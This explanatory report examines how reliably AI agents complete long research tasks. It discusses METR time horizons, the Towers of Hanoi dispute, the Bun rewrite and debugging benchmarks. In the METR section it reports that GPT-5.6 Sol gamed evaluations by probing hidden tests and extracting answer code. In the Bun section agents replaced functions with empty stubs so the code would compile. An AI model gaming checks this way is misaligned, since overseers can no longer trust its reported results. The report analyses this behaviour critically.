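Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer, did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history contained only wrong answers or only correct ones. The training may have made them more likely to produce the correct result instead of the likely continuation. Deleting the working from earlier turns, as the software did, may also have helped by letting the model start each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

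Written working also increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. Large models without it could not reliably add more than six numbers. Using written working, GPT-5, released in 2025, added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models still depend on writing things down. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, gave models more than 30,000 questions in mathematics, coding and other fields without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of just over three minutes, and the horizon for the best models had been doubling only about once a year.

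Adding up numbers is much easier than research, so success at it doesn't show that a model could complete a research project. The test also gives no credit for repairing a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a website. In AI research, the equivalent would be an agent that wrongly records early on that its training data are complete, when a faulty program has dropped part of them, and then interprets every later result on that assumption.

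Later tests of this mechanism have mostly used small or old models. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain of links, each visible only after it had inspected the one before. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links but only 27% of the time with 16, and no model completed more than a third of the 16-link chains. Across all the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Part of that drop may come from earlier errors carried forward, since a wrong account balance stays wrong even if the model handles the next transaction correctly. These results confirm that older models deteriorate during long tasks, but they are weak evidence about the systems that AI companies now use for research.

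### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment on long tasks comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

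In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. For the Towers of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were well below their output limit. Even when the prompt included the solution method, so that the models only had to follow it, they failed at about the same size. The team concluded that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

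Compounding errors could explain much of the collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve 53% of six-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. Sinha and colleagues interpret the failures as problems with execution, since the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. But a steady error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disk puzzle and went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks. With a steady rate, the first mistake would have come at about the same point in both.

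Critics argued that the test was at fault. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, noted that models sometimes broke off a long list of moves and wrote that they were keeping it short. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds three, and the Apple team had counted those cases as failures.

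In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited their river results to fewer than six pairs and noted that most models had already failed with three, which takes only 11 moves. They answered the objection about length by pointing out that the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. A model that had merely stopped writing would have left a correct but unfinished list. The Apple team has the better argument on this point. But Lawsen's program matters more for AI research, because an agent can write code to do thousands of identical steps. It can't do the same for a series of judgements that each depend on the last result.

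In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Towers of Hanoi moves a few at a time, which removed the pressure on output length, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse and often moved disks back and forth in endless loops. In the river puzzle, however, the model reliably ferried 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which takes about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore only part of what makes a task hard.

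Five months after the Apple study, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

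If each answer is right with probability *p* and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, a vote between the right answer and a single rival comes out right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Meyerson and colleagues measured roughly one wrong answer in a thousand. At that rate, a single pass through the million-step puzzle would contain about a thousand mistakes. If the system accepts an answer only once it leads by three votes, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in a billion per step, and the system completes the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

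This result disproves the claim that an unreliable model can never complete a very long task. But the method works only if mistakes are mostly independent and the right answer is more common than any wrong one. One step needed 18 rounds of voting because the same error kept recurring. The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and the position of the disks contained all the information needed for the next call. Research projects can rarely be divided into such self-contained steps. If most copies of a model share the same mistaken idea about why an experiment failed, that idea will win the vote.

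### What fits in the context window

A model can only work with the text in its context window, the amount it can take in at once. For an agent, that text includes its instructions, the files it has opened, the output of its tools and its own earlier reasoning. At Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens per working day, a window of a million tokens would hold at most two days of work.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the context window from the number of steps in a task and from memory, or whether information survives from one step or session to the next. An agent can do a long task with a short window if its software keeps summarising what has happened so far. A system with a huge window may retain nothing once the session ends. Ordinary use doesn't change the model, so the only information a new session has about earlier ones is what a person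 or the agent has written down.

A summary can leave out a detail that later matters. In the project that compares easy-first training with ordinary training, the notes might record that the sorted model did worse but omit that its data file was slightly smaller than expected. An agent starting from those notes the next morning would have no reason to suspect the sorting program. A human researcher might remember the odd file size, or that a colleague ran into the same fault last year, even if they never wrote it down.

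Shortening the context can help or harm. Sinha and colleagues improved the accuracy of non-reasoning models by removing earlier turns, along with the wrong answers in them. In Mittal's tests, success fell faster as tasks got longer when the model kept only a short summary of its state and lost older history. Mittal attributes this to the model no longer being able to use its earlier reasoning. The million-step system worked with almost no history because the positions of the disks were a complete summary of the task so far.

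Writing the right things down helps a model keep track of a long task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, a counter stayed correct when the model wrote it out at each step. In a related test by Pai and Xian with 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones, the model had to keep track of the round without writing it down, and lost count. But an agent has to know in advance what will matter, which is easy for a counter and hard for an open research question.

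More recent evidence suggests that memory and planning still limit current models. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests whether agents can make scientific discoveries in simulated worlds. A strong model with a high reasoning setting solved most single questions and short investigations, but only 8 of 14 investigations with eight stages, while a reference solver completed 13. In exploratory trials, GPT-6.1 Sol had the clearest room for improvement in investigations of 12 to 20 stages, where it had to remember earlier findings and plan around them. These trials used development versions of the tasks, so they are weaker evidence than the main test. They also don't show whether the model forgot its earlier findings or remembered them but planned badly.

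## How long can current systems work without human help?

Puzzles and simulated worlds help explain why agents fail at long tasks, but we learn little from them about how much ordinary technical work an agent can finish by itself. The best-known measure of this ability is METR's 50% time horizon. It is based on how long tasks take people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR calculates the horizon in four steps.

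1. **Collect tasks.** The set that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. **Time people.** METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed (using the geometric mean). For tasks that nobody tried or completed, it relies on an estimate.
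3. **Run the model.** The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. Reviewers look for cheating.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time, and reads off the lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% gives a horizon of *h* × (¼)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if the curve is flatter it is a smaller fraction still.

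METR times people who are new to the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster. The horizon also applies only to this kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (January 2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

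| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | 16 hours or more |

The first five figures come from the table METR (January 2026) published when it enlarged its task set. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

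The doubling time of about three months since 2024 comes from the enlarged set of tasks, which gives 89 days. The old set gives 109 days. Most of the models were the same in both calculations, so the choice of tasks alone can noticeably change the apparent speed of progress.

The trend is still more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

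Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder as they lengthen. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the easier range of 2 to 30 minutes. But this can't explain the rapid growth of the past two years, because the rise from one hour to twelve was above that range.

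By early 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just five of those, and none took longer than 30 hours. So a few tasks could change a model's result a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

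METR (June 2026) got three very different results when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some attempts it used intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained, and in another task it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
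|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and would not enable fully automated AI research.

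METR published a new set of evaluations on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, but a model may still find a way to pass without doing the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

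### Why is the 80% horizon so much shorter?

Ord's half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, which implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, using the older set of tasks, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. But METR's figure was 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

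Hamilton's revision, in which the failure rate declines during a task, predicts 44 minutes with *k* at 0.6, which is closer to METR's figure but still too high. Matching that figure would require a *k* of about 0.48. Opus 4.5 can complete half of five-hour tasks, but it does worse on short tasks than either prediction implies.

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would be expected to succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64.

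An extreme example shows how such differences can produce the gap. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the other half. It would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches METR's curve for Opus 4.5. No real agent is like this, since such an agent would also complete half of all year-long tasks. But an agent's 80% horizon can be short because it is bad at certain kinds of task, even if it can keep working on the others without trouble.

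If an agent's failures were random, a second attempt would often succeed. If it always fails at a certain kind of task, retrying doesn't help. People can learn which tasks to keep for themselves, but those tasks could then become the bottleneck.

Some of the gap comes from METR's method. METR fits a single curve to all of an agent's results and reads both horizons from it, so a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve and widen the gap. As a test, METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. That raised the 80% horizon from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to nearly a quarter, much closer to the third that the half-life model predicts.

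Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because some tasks that METR lists as short are really long. METR found that the time one person takes on a task is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, and an estimated time is usually within a factor of four. It guessed that correcting for these errors would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it thought no change or a 50% rise was also possible. The mistake that METR corrected in March had also lowered 80% horizons, and the 27-minute figure predates that correction.

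The half-life model therefore fails the test by less than the figures of 93 and 27 minutes suggest. But these corrections don't explain the GPT-5 result, because it comes directly from repeated attempts at the same tasks. A constant failure rate per minute, the same for every task, can't explain why GPT-5 always succeeds at so many tasks and always fails at so many others.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for some research work. An agent that quietly ruins one training run in five would be expensive to employ. METR thinks measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty, and it has far fewer.

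### Real research tasks at OpenAI

METR's tasks are much less messy than research. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points to METR's 16-point messiness scale. METR's original longer tasks averaged 3.2 on this scale, and none scored above 8. METR rated writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes figures on the tasks its own researchers give to agents. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

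Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction, but it means that success with an intern's tasks is poor evidence of what the system could do alone.

OpenAI updated the figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), and this time reported how often agents succeeded without any intervention:

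| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress, but even in October agents completed fewer than half of these tasks unaided. The figures cover tasks of a working day or less, so they can't confirm the claim about tasks that take a few days. OpenAI also cautions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), that part of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Researchers who have learned what agents do well will delegate more of those tasks, which will raise the success rate even if the agents stay the same. They may also delegate harder tasks, which would lower it.

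Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists 79% for monitoring training runs, 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents succeeded 35% of the time at launching training runs and 25% of the time on code for the systems that run finished models. The last figure suggests that some coding is hard for AI, even though coding is supposed to be its strongest skill.

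Ramez Naam used OpenAI's September chart to argue that agents are far less independent than benchmarks suggest. As Naam read it, agents completed only 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help, and the 80% horizon over the first seven months of the year was roughly 15 minutes. The chart groups tasks by length, so the exact horizon depends on how one interpolates between groups, but about 15 minutes is plausible if the shortest group is at 86%.

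As a rough check, we can fit METR's type of curve to the November figures, taking the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the typical task length. The two October points give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March points give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. On this calculation, the length of task that agents complete half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed.

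The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they come from extending a line through two points to much shorter tasks. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The 50% figures are more reliable because they lie close to the data.

Naam's conclusions from the chart are more open to dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. He calculated that benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

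Naam calculated those factors by comparing the companies' data with horizons of six to nine hours, which he extrapolated from a capabilities index. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own measurements is three to four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 11 to 15 times the OpenAI figure. Much of the remaining gap could come from differences in how the two organisations measure the time a task takes a person. Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so a task that METR lists as two hours might take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes.

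An intervention doesn't always mean the agent would have failed. A researcher might step in because they have changed their mind or can save the agent time. But other features of the data could make agents look better than they are. OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes, and TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Naam himself wrote in September that the comparison was not like for like.

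He is still right that METR's time horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can do research without help. OpenAI's figures are less carefully controlled, but they cover the work that would have to be automated for an intelligence explosion.

### A program of 535,496 lines

The rewriting of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, is the most impressive case of AI doing a long job with little help. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how AI agents did this in 11 days in May. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He isn't a neutral witness, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and he used an early version of its model Claude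 Fable 5 for the work.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, which produced a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for faults, and another then made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

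None of the code worked at first. The Rust compiler, which checks a program before it can run, found about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided them up. Then they ran Bun's existing tests and fixed what failed. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. By the end, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

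Anthropic has shipped the new version inside Claude Code, its coding agent, since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code in July and found evidence that it included the new version.

Sumner supervised the agents, spending most of the 11 days reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, copies of the model interfered with each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they removed the error messages by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, so he had the reviewers reject such workarounds. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis by kiriz, traced 88 of the project's several thousand recorded changes, including decisions about the program's structure, to Sumner's own computer.

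Three engineer-years of work also don't amount to a three-year time horizon. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people or agents could do them separately. Three engineer-years is about 6,000 hours, or about four hours per file. Tasks of that length were well within the range of the best models METR had tested at the time. Some of the work involved the whole program, such as untangling parts that depended on each other, but most of it came in small pieces with a clear way to tell whether each was finished.

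The agents could check their work against the old program, which defined what the new one should do. The compiler also rejected many mistakes automatically and showed where they were. Bun's tests worked on the new version without changes because they were written in a different language from the program. On one system, they made nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

Even so, Sumner counted 19 new faults that got through, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a check that Rust removes from the released version, so the program worked during development but part of it failed after release.

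Some AI research is like the Bun port. For example, a team that moves its training code to a new kind of chip can compare the new results with the old ones. The trial of easy-first training has no old version to compare with. If a bug makes the sorting program drop the hardest problems, the code still runs, and the worse score looks like evidence against the idea.

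## Can AI systems debug AI research?

When ordinary software goes wrong, someone usually knows what it should have done. If a payroll program pays an employee twice, a programmer can reproduce the error, trace it to a line of code, fix it and check that the amount is right. But a team runs an AI experiment because it doesn't know the answer yet, so a low score alone can't show whether the idea is bad or the experiment is broken.

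Neural networks also tend to compensate for mistakes in how they are trained. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that training often fails silently. In one example, a programmer mirrors some training images to add variety but forgets to mirror the labels. The network can learn to recognise mirrored images and flip its own answers, so it still works fairly well and the programmer has no reason to look for a mistake.

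Some faults raise the score. If test questions have leaked into the training data, the model can memorize the answers, and a useless method may look like a breakthrough. Mislabelled training data usually lower the score, but if the test set contains the same wrong labels, a model that has learned the mistakes is scored as correct for repeating them.

A faulty learning-rate schedule is harder to spot. The learning rate sets how much the model changes after each batch of examples, and developers usually lower it as training goes on. If the rate falls too early, the model stops improving too soon and looks as if it has reached its limit.

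A programmer can often check a suspected bug by rerunning a failing test in seconds, but a researcher may have to train the model again, which can take a lot of time and computing power. Even then, two runs of the same program can give different results, because the model's starting values and the order of its data are usually random. Some faults appear only in large models, which take the most computing power to retrain.

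### From a bad score to its cause

In the trial of easy-first training discussed earlier, both models train for four days without an error message. On a test of 1,000 questions, the model given problems from easiest to hardest gets 40% right, and the model given shuffled problems gets 46%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the six-point gap. At least five other explanations are possible.

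| Possible cause | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The sorting program dropped the hardest problems | Count the problems in both files | A minute |
| Many difficulty labels are wrong | Have someone check 100 problems by hand | A few hours |
| Test questions leaked into the training data, and the shuffled model remembers them better | Score both models on newly written questions | A day, no new training |
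| The learning-rate schedule doesn't suit sorted data | Train both models again with a different schedule | Two training runs |
| Easy-first training doesn't work | Rule out the other causes, then repeat the trial with new random starting values | Several training runs |

The team should start with the quickest tests, even if they are unlikely to find anything. If it sees a 10% chance that problems are missing and a 40% chance that the schedule is at fault, it should still count the problems first, because that takes a minute and retraining takes days. If only one cause is at work and each test is conclusive, the team can minimize the expected time to find it by testing causes in order of probability divided by test time, highest first.

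Suppose the files match, the labels are sound and the gap is just as large on new questions. The schedule and the idea itself remain. The learning rate falls during training, and the sorted data put the hard problems last, so that model meets them when it can barely learn any more. The shuffled model meets hard problems throughout. To separate the two explanations, the team trains both models again with a constant learning rate, and gets these scores:

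| | Falling learning rate | Constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled problems | 46% | 43% |
| Easy problems first | 40% | 44% |

The gap has disappeared, which suggests that the schedule caused it. The team had to retrain both models to learn this. If it had retrained only the sorted one, it would have compared the new 44% with the old 46% and concluded that easy-first training still made things worse. The two extra runs, which brought the total to four, showed that the first trial was unfair. But the one-point lead in the second column could easily be chance, so the team still doesn't know whether easy-first training helps.

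An agent could work through the first three tests from a checklist. The fourth is harder to think of because the sorting program and the schedule each work as intended, and the problem comes from using them together.

### Problems that delayed OpenAI's own projects

The most direct evidence on this kind of debugging comes from OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test OpenAI built from 20 research and engineering problems in its own work. Each problem had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had affected large training runs or product launches. The model gets the code and the records of the run and has to explain what went wrong, for example why performance suddenly dropped or why a measurement taken during training looked odd.

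OpenAI publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex lists the test under AI self-improvement. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.2-Codex that December, the company's models solved fewer than one in ten problems. The test has only 20 problems, so each is worth five percentage points, and small differences between those models mean little.

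The choice of problems partly explains the low scores. OpenAI picked faults that had taken its own staff a day or more to solve and left out the many that someone finds within minutes. The people who solved them also knew the systems well and could run new experiments. A score of 5% therefore doesn't mean a model misses 95% of the faults in everyday research. The test's advantage over public benchmarks is that its problems come from inside the company, so a model is unlikely to have read the answers online.

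OpenAI's more recent models are better at research, but Chan and colleagues' statement that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks suggests that the weakness persisted into September 2026. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in a larger version called Astra and a smaller one called Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, lists five self-improvement tests from the GPT-6.2 card, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A isn't among them. The evidence on GPT-6.2 comes instead from one of the five, Internal Research Debugging, in which the model receives code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to identify the cause. This test measures a similar skill, but its scores can't extend the series of OpenAI-Proof Q&A scores because the problems are different.

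The other four tests on Mowshowitz's list ask for results that a program can measure:

- **KernelGen 1P:** write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output.
- **NanoGPT:** reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** improve a trained model on a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
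- **MLE-Bench Revised:** train a model on competition data and predict examples it hasn't seen.

Mowshowitz calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump. In that test, an agent can try many changes and keep whatever makes training faster, without understanding why a change worked. This is real research ability and may be enough for much of the work of tuning a system. But it helps less with a failed experiment, where the agent has to decide which of several explanations is true before the team drops the idea or runs a larger trial. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement overall, but that rating doesn't show how well the model can diagnose a failed experiment.

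OpenAI's agents also do well at monitoring training runs, but an agent can notice that a curve has jumped without knowing the reason.

### Debuggers and reproduced papers

Early in 2025, AI systems were poor even at ordinary interactive debugging. Yuan, Moss and colleagues at Microsoft Research built *debug-gym* (2025), an environment in which a model can use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows the values inside it. A person would use one to watch where a calculation goes wrong, whereas models mostly read the code and guessed. The researchers tested them on 300 faults from real software projects:

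| Model | Without a debugger | With a debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% |

The debugger helped all three models, but even the best failed to fix more than half the faults. The Microsoft team suspected that models had seen too few examples of people debugging step by step, since public code mostly shows the finished repair. These results are now out of date, as the Bun port shows.

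AI has also become much better at reproducing published results. In *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. The best agent in the original study completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78% with automatic marking. When his team checked the answers by hand and corrected the marking errors, the score rose to 95%.

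*PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), is harder because the agent gets the paper without its code and has to write the program itself. The best agent in the original study earned 21% of the marks. Researchers had agreed in advance on what a successful reproduction had to contain, and the paper states the expected results, so an agent can detect an error by comparing its results with the paper's. Progress on reproduction therefore shows that AI can repair research code when it is given the target, but is much weaker evidence that AI can judge a surprising result in a new experiment.

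### When the test is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard measure of how well AI repairs real software, shows how faulty tests can distort a score. Its 500 problems come from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a new function to have a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still score as low as 84%.

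The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the published fix can supply the exact name a flawed test requires, so the test can raise that model's score while lowering the score of a model that works out its own solution.

Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's audit can't show how common this is, because it covered problems that models tended to fail, and lenient tests would mostly be found among the problems they passed. In March 2026, METR asked maintainers of some of the projects to review AI repairs that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected about half. Some of the rejected repairs worked but were badly written, so the share that was wrong is smaller.

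In research, a test that is too lenient does more damage than one that is too strict. An overly strict test wastes time by making an agent keep working on correct code, but a lenient one lets a faulty experiment through, and the team may plan its next experiments around the result.

### Why are security flaws easier?

AI systems have become extremely good at finding one kind of fault, security flaws in software. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter article from February 2026, describes how Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 ordinary programming tools and had it search open-source software for these flaws. It found more than 500 previously unknown ones, and human researchers confirmed each one. When the usual methods turned up nothing, the model read the history of changes to the code and worked out where a flaw was likely to be.

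Newer models have gone further. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In case the model had seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

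The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute hadn't planted a route, so Astra had to find its own.

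These results show that AI can find subtle faults in unfamiliar code. But a model looking for security flaws can test each guess by trying the attack. If it gets into a machine it shouldn't be able to enter, the flaw is real. Otherwise it can try another idea, and a thousand wrong guesses use little more than computing time. Researchers can't catch a wrong explanation of a failed experiment this way. They may accept it, change the training method and see the score rise for an unrelated reason.

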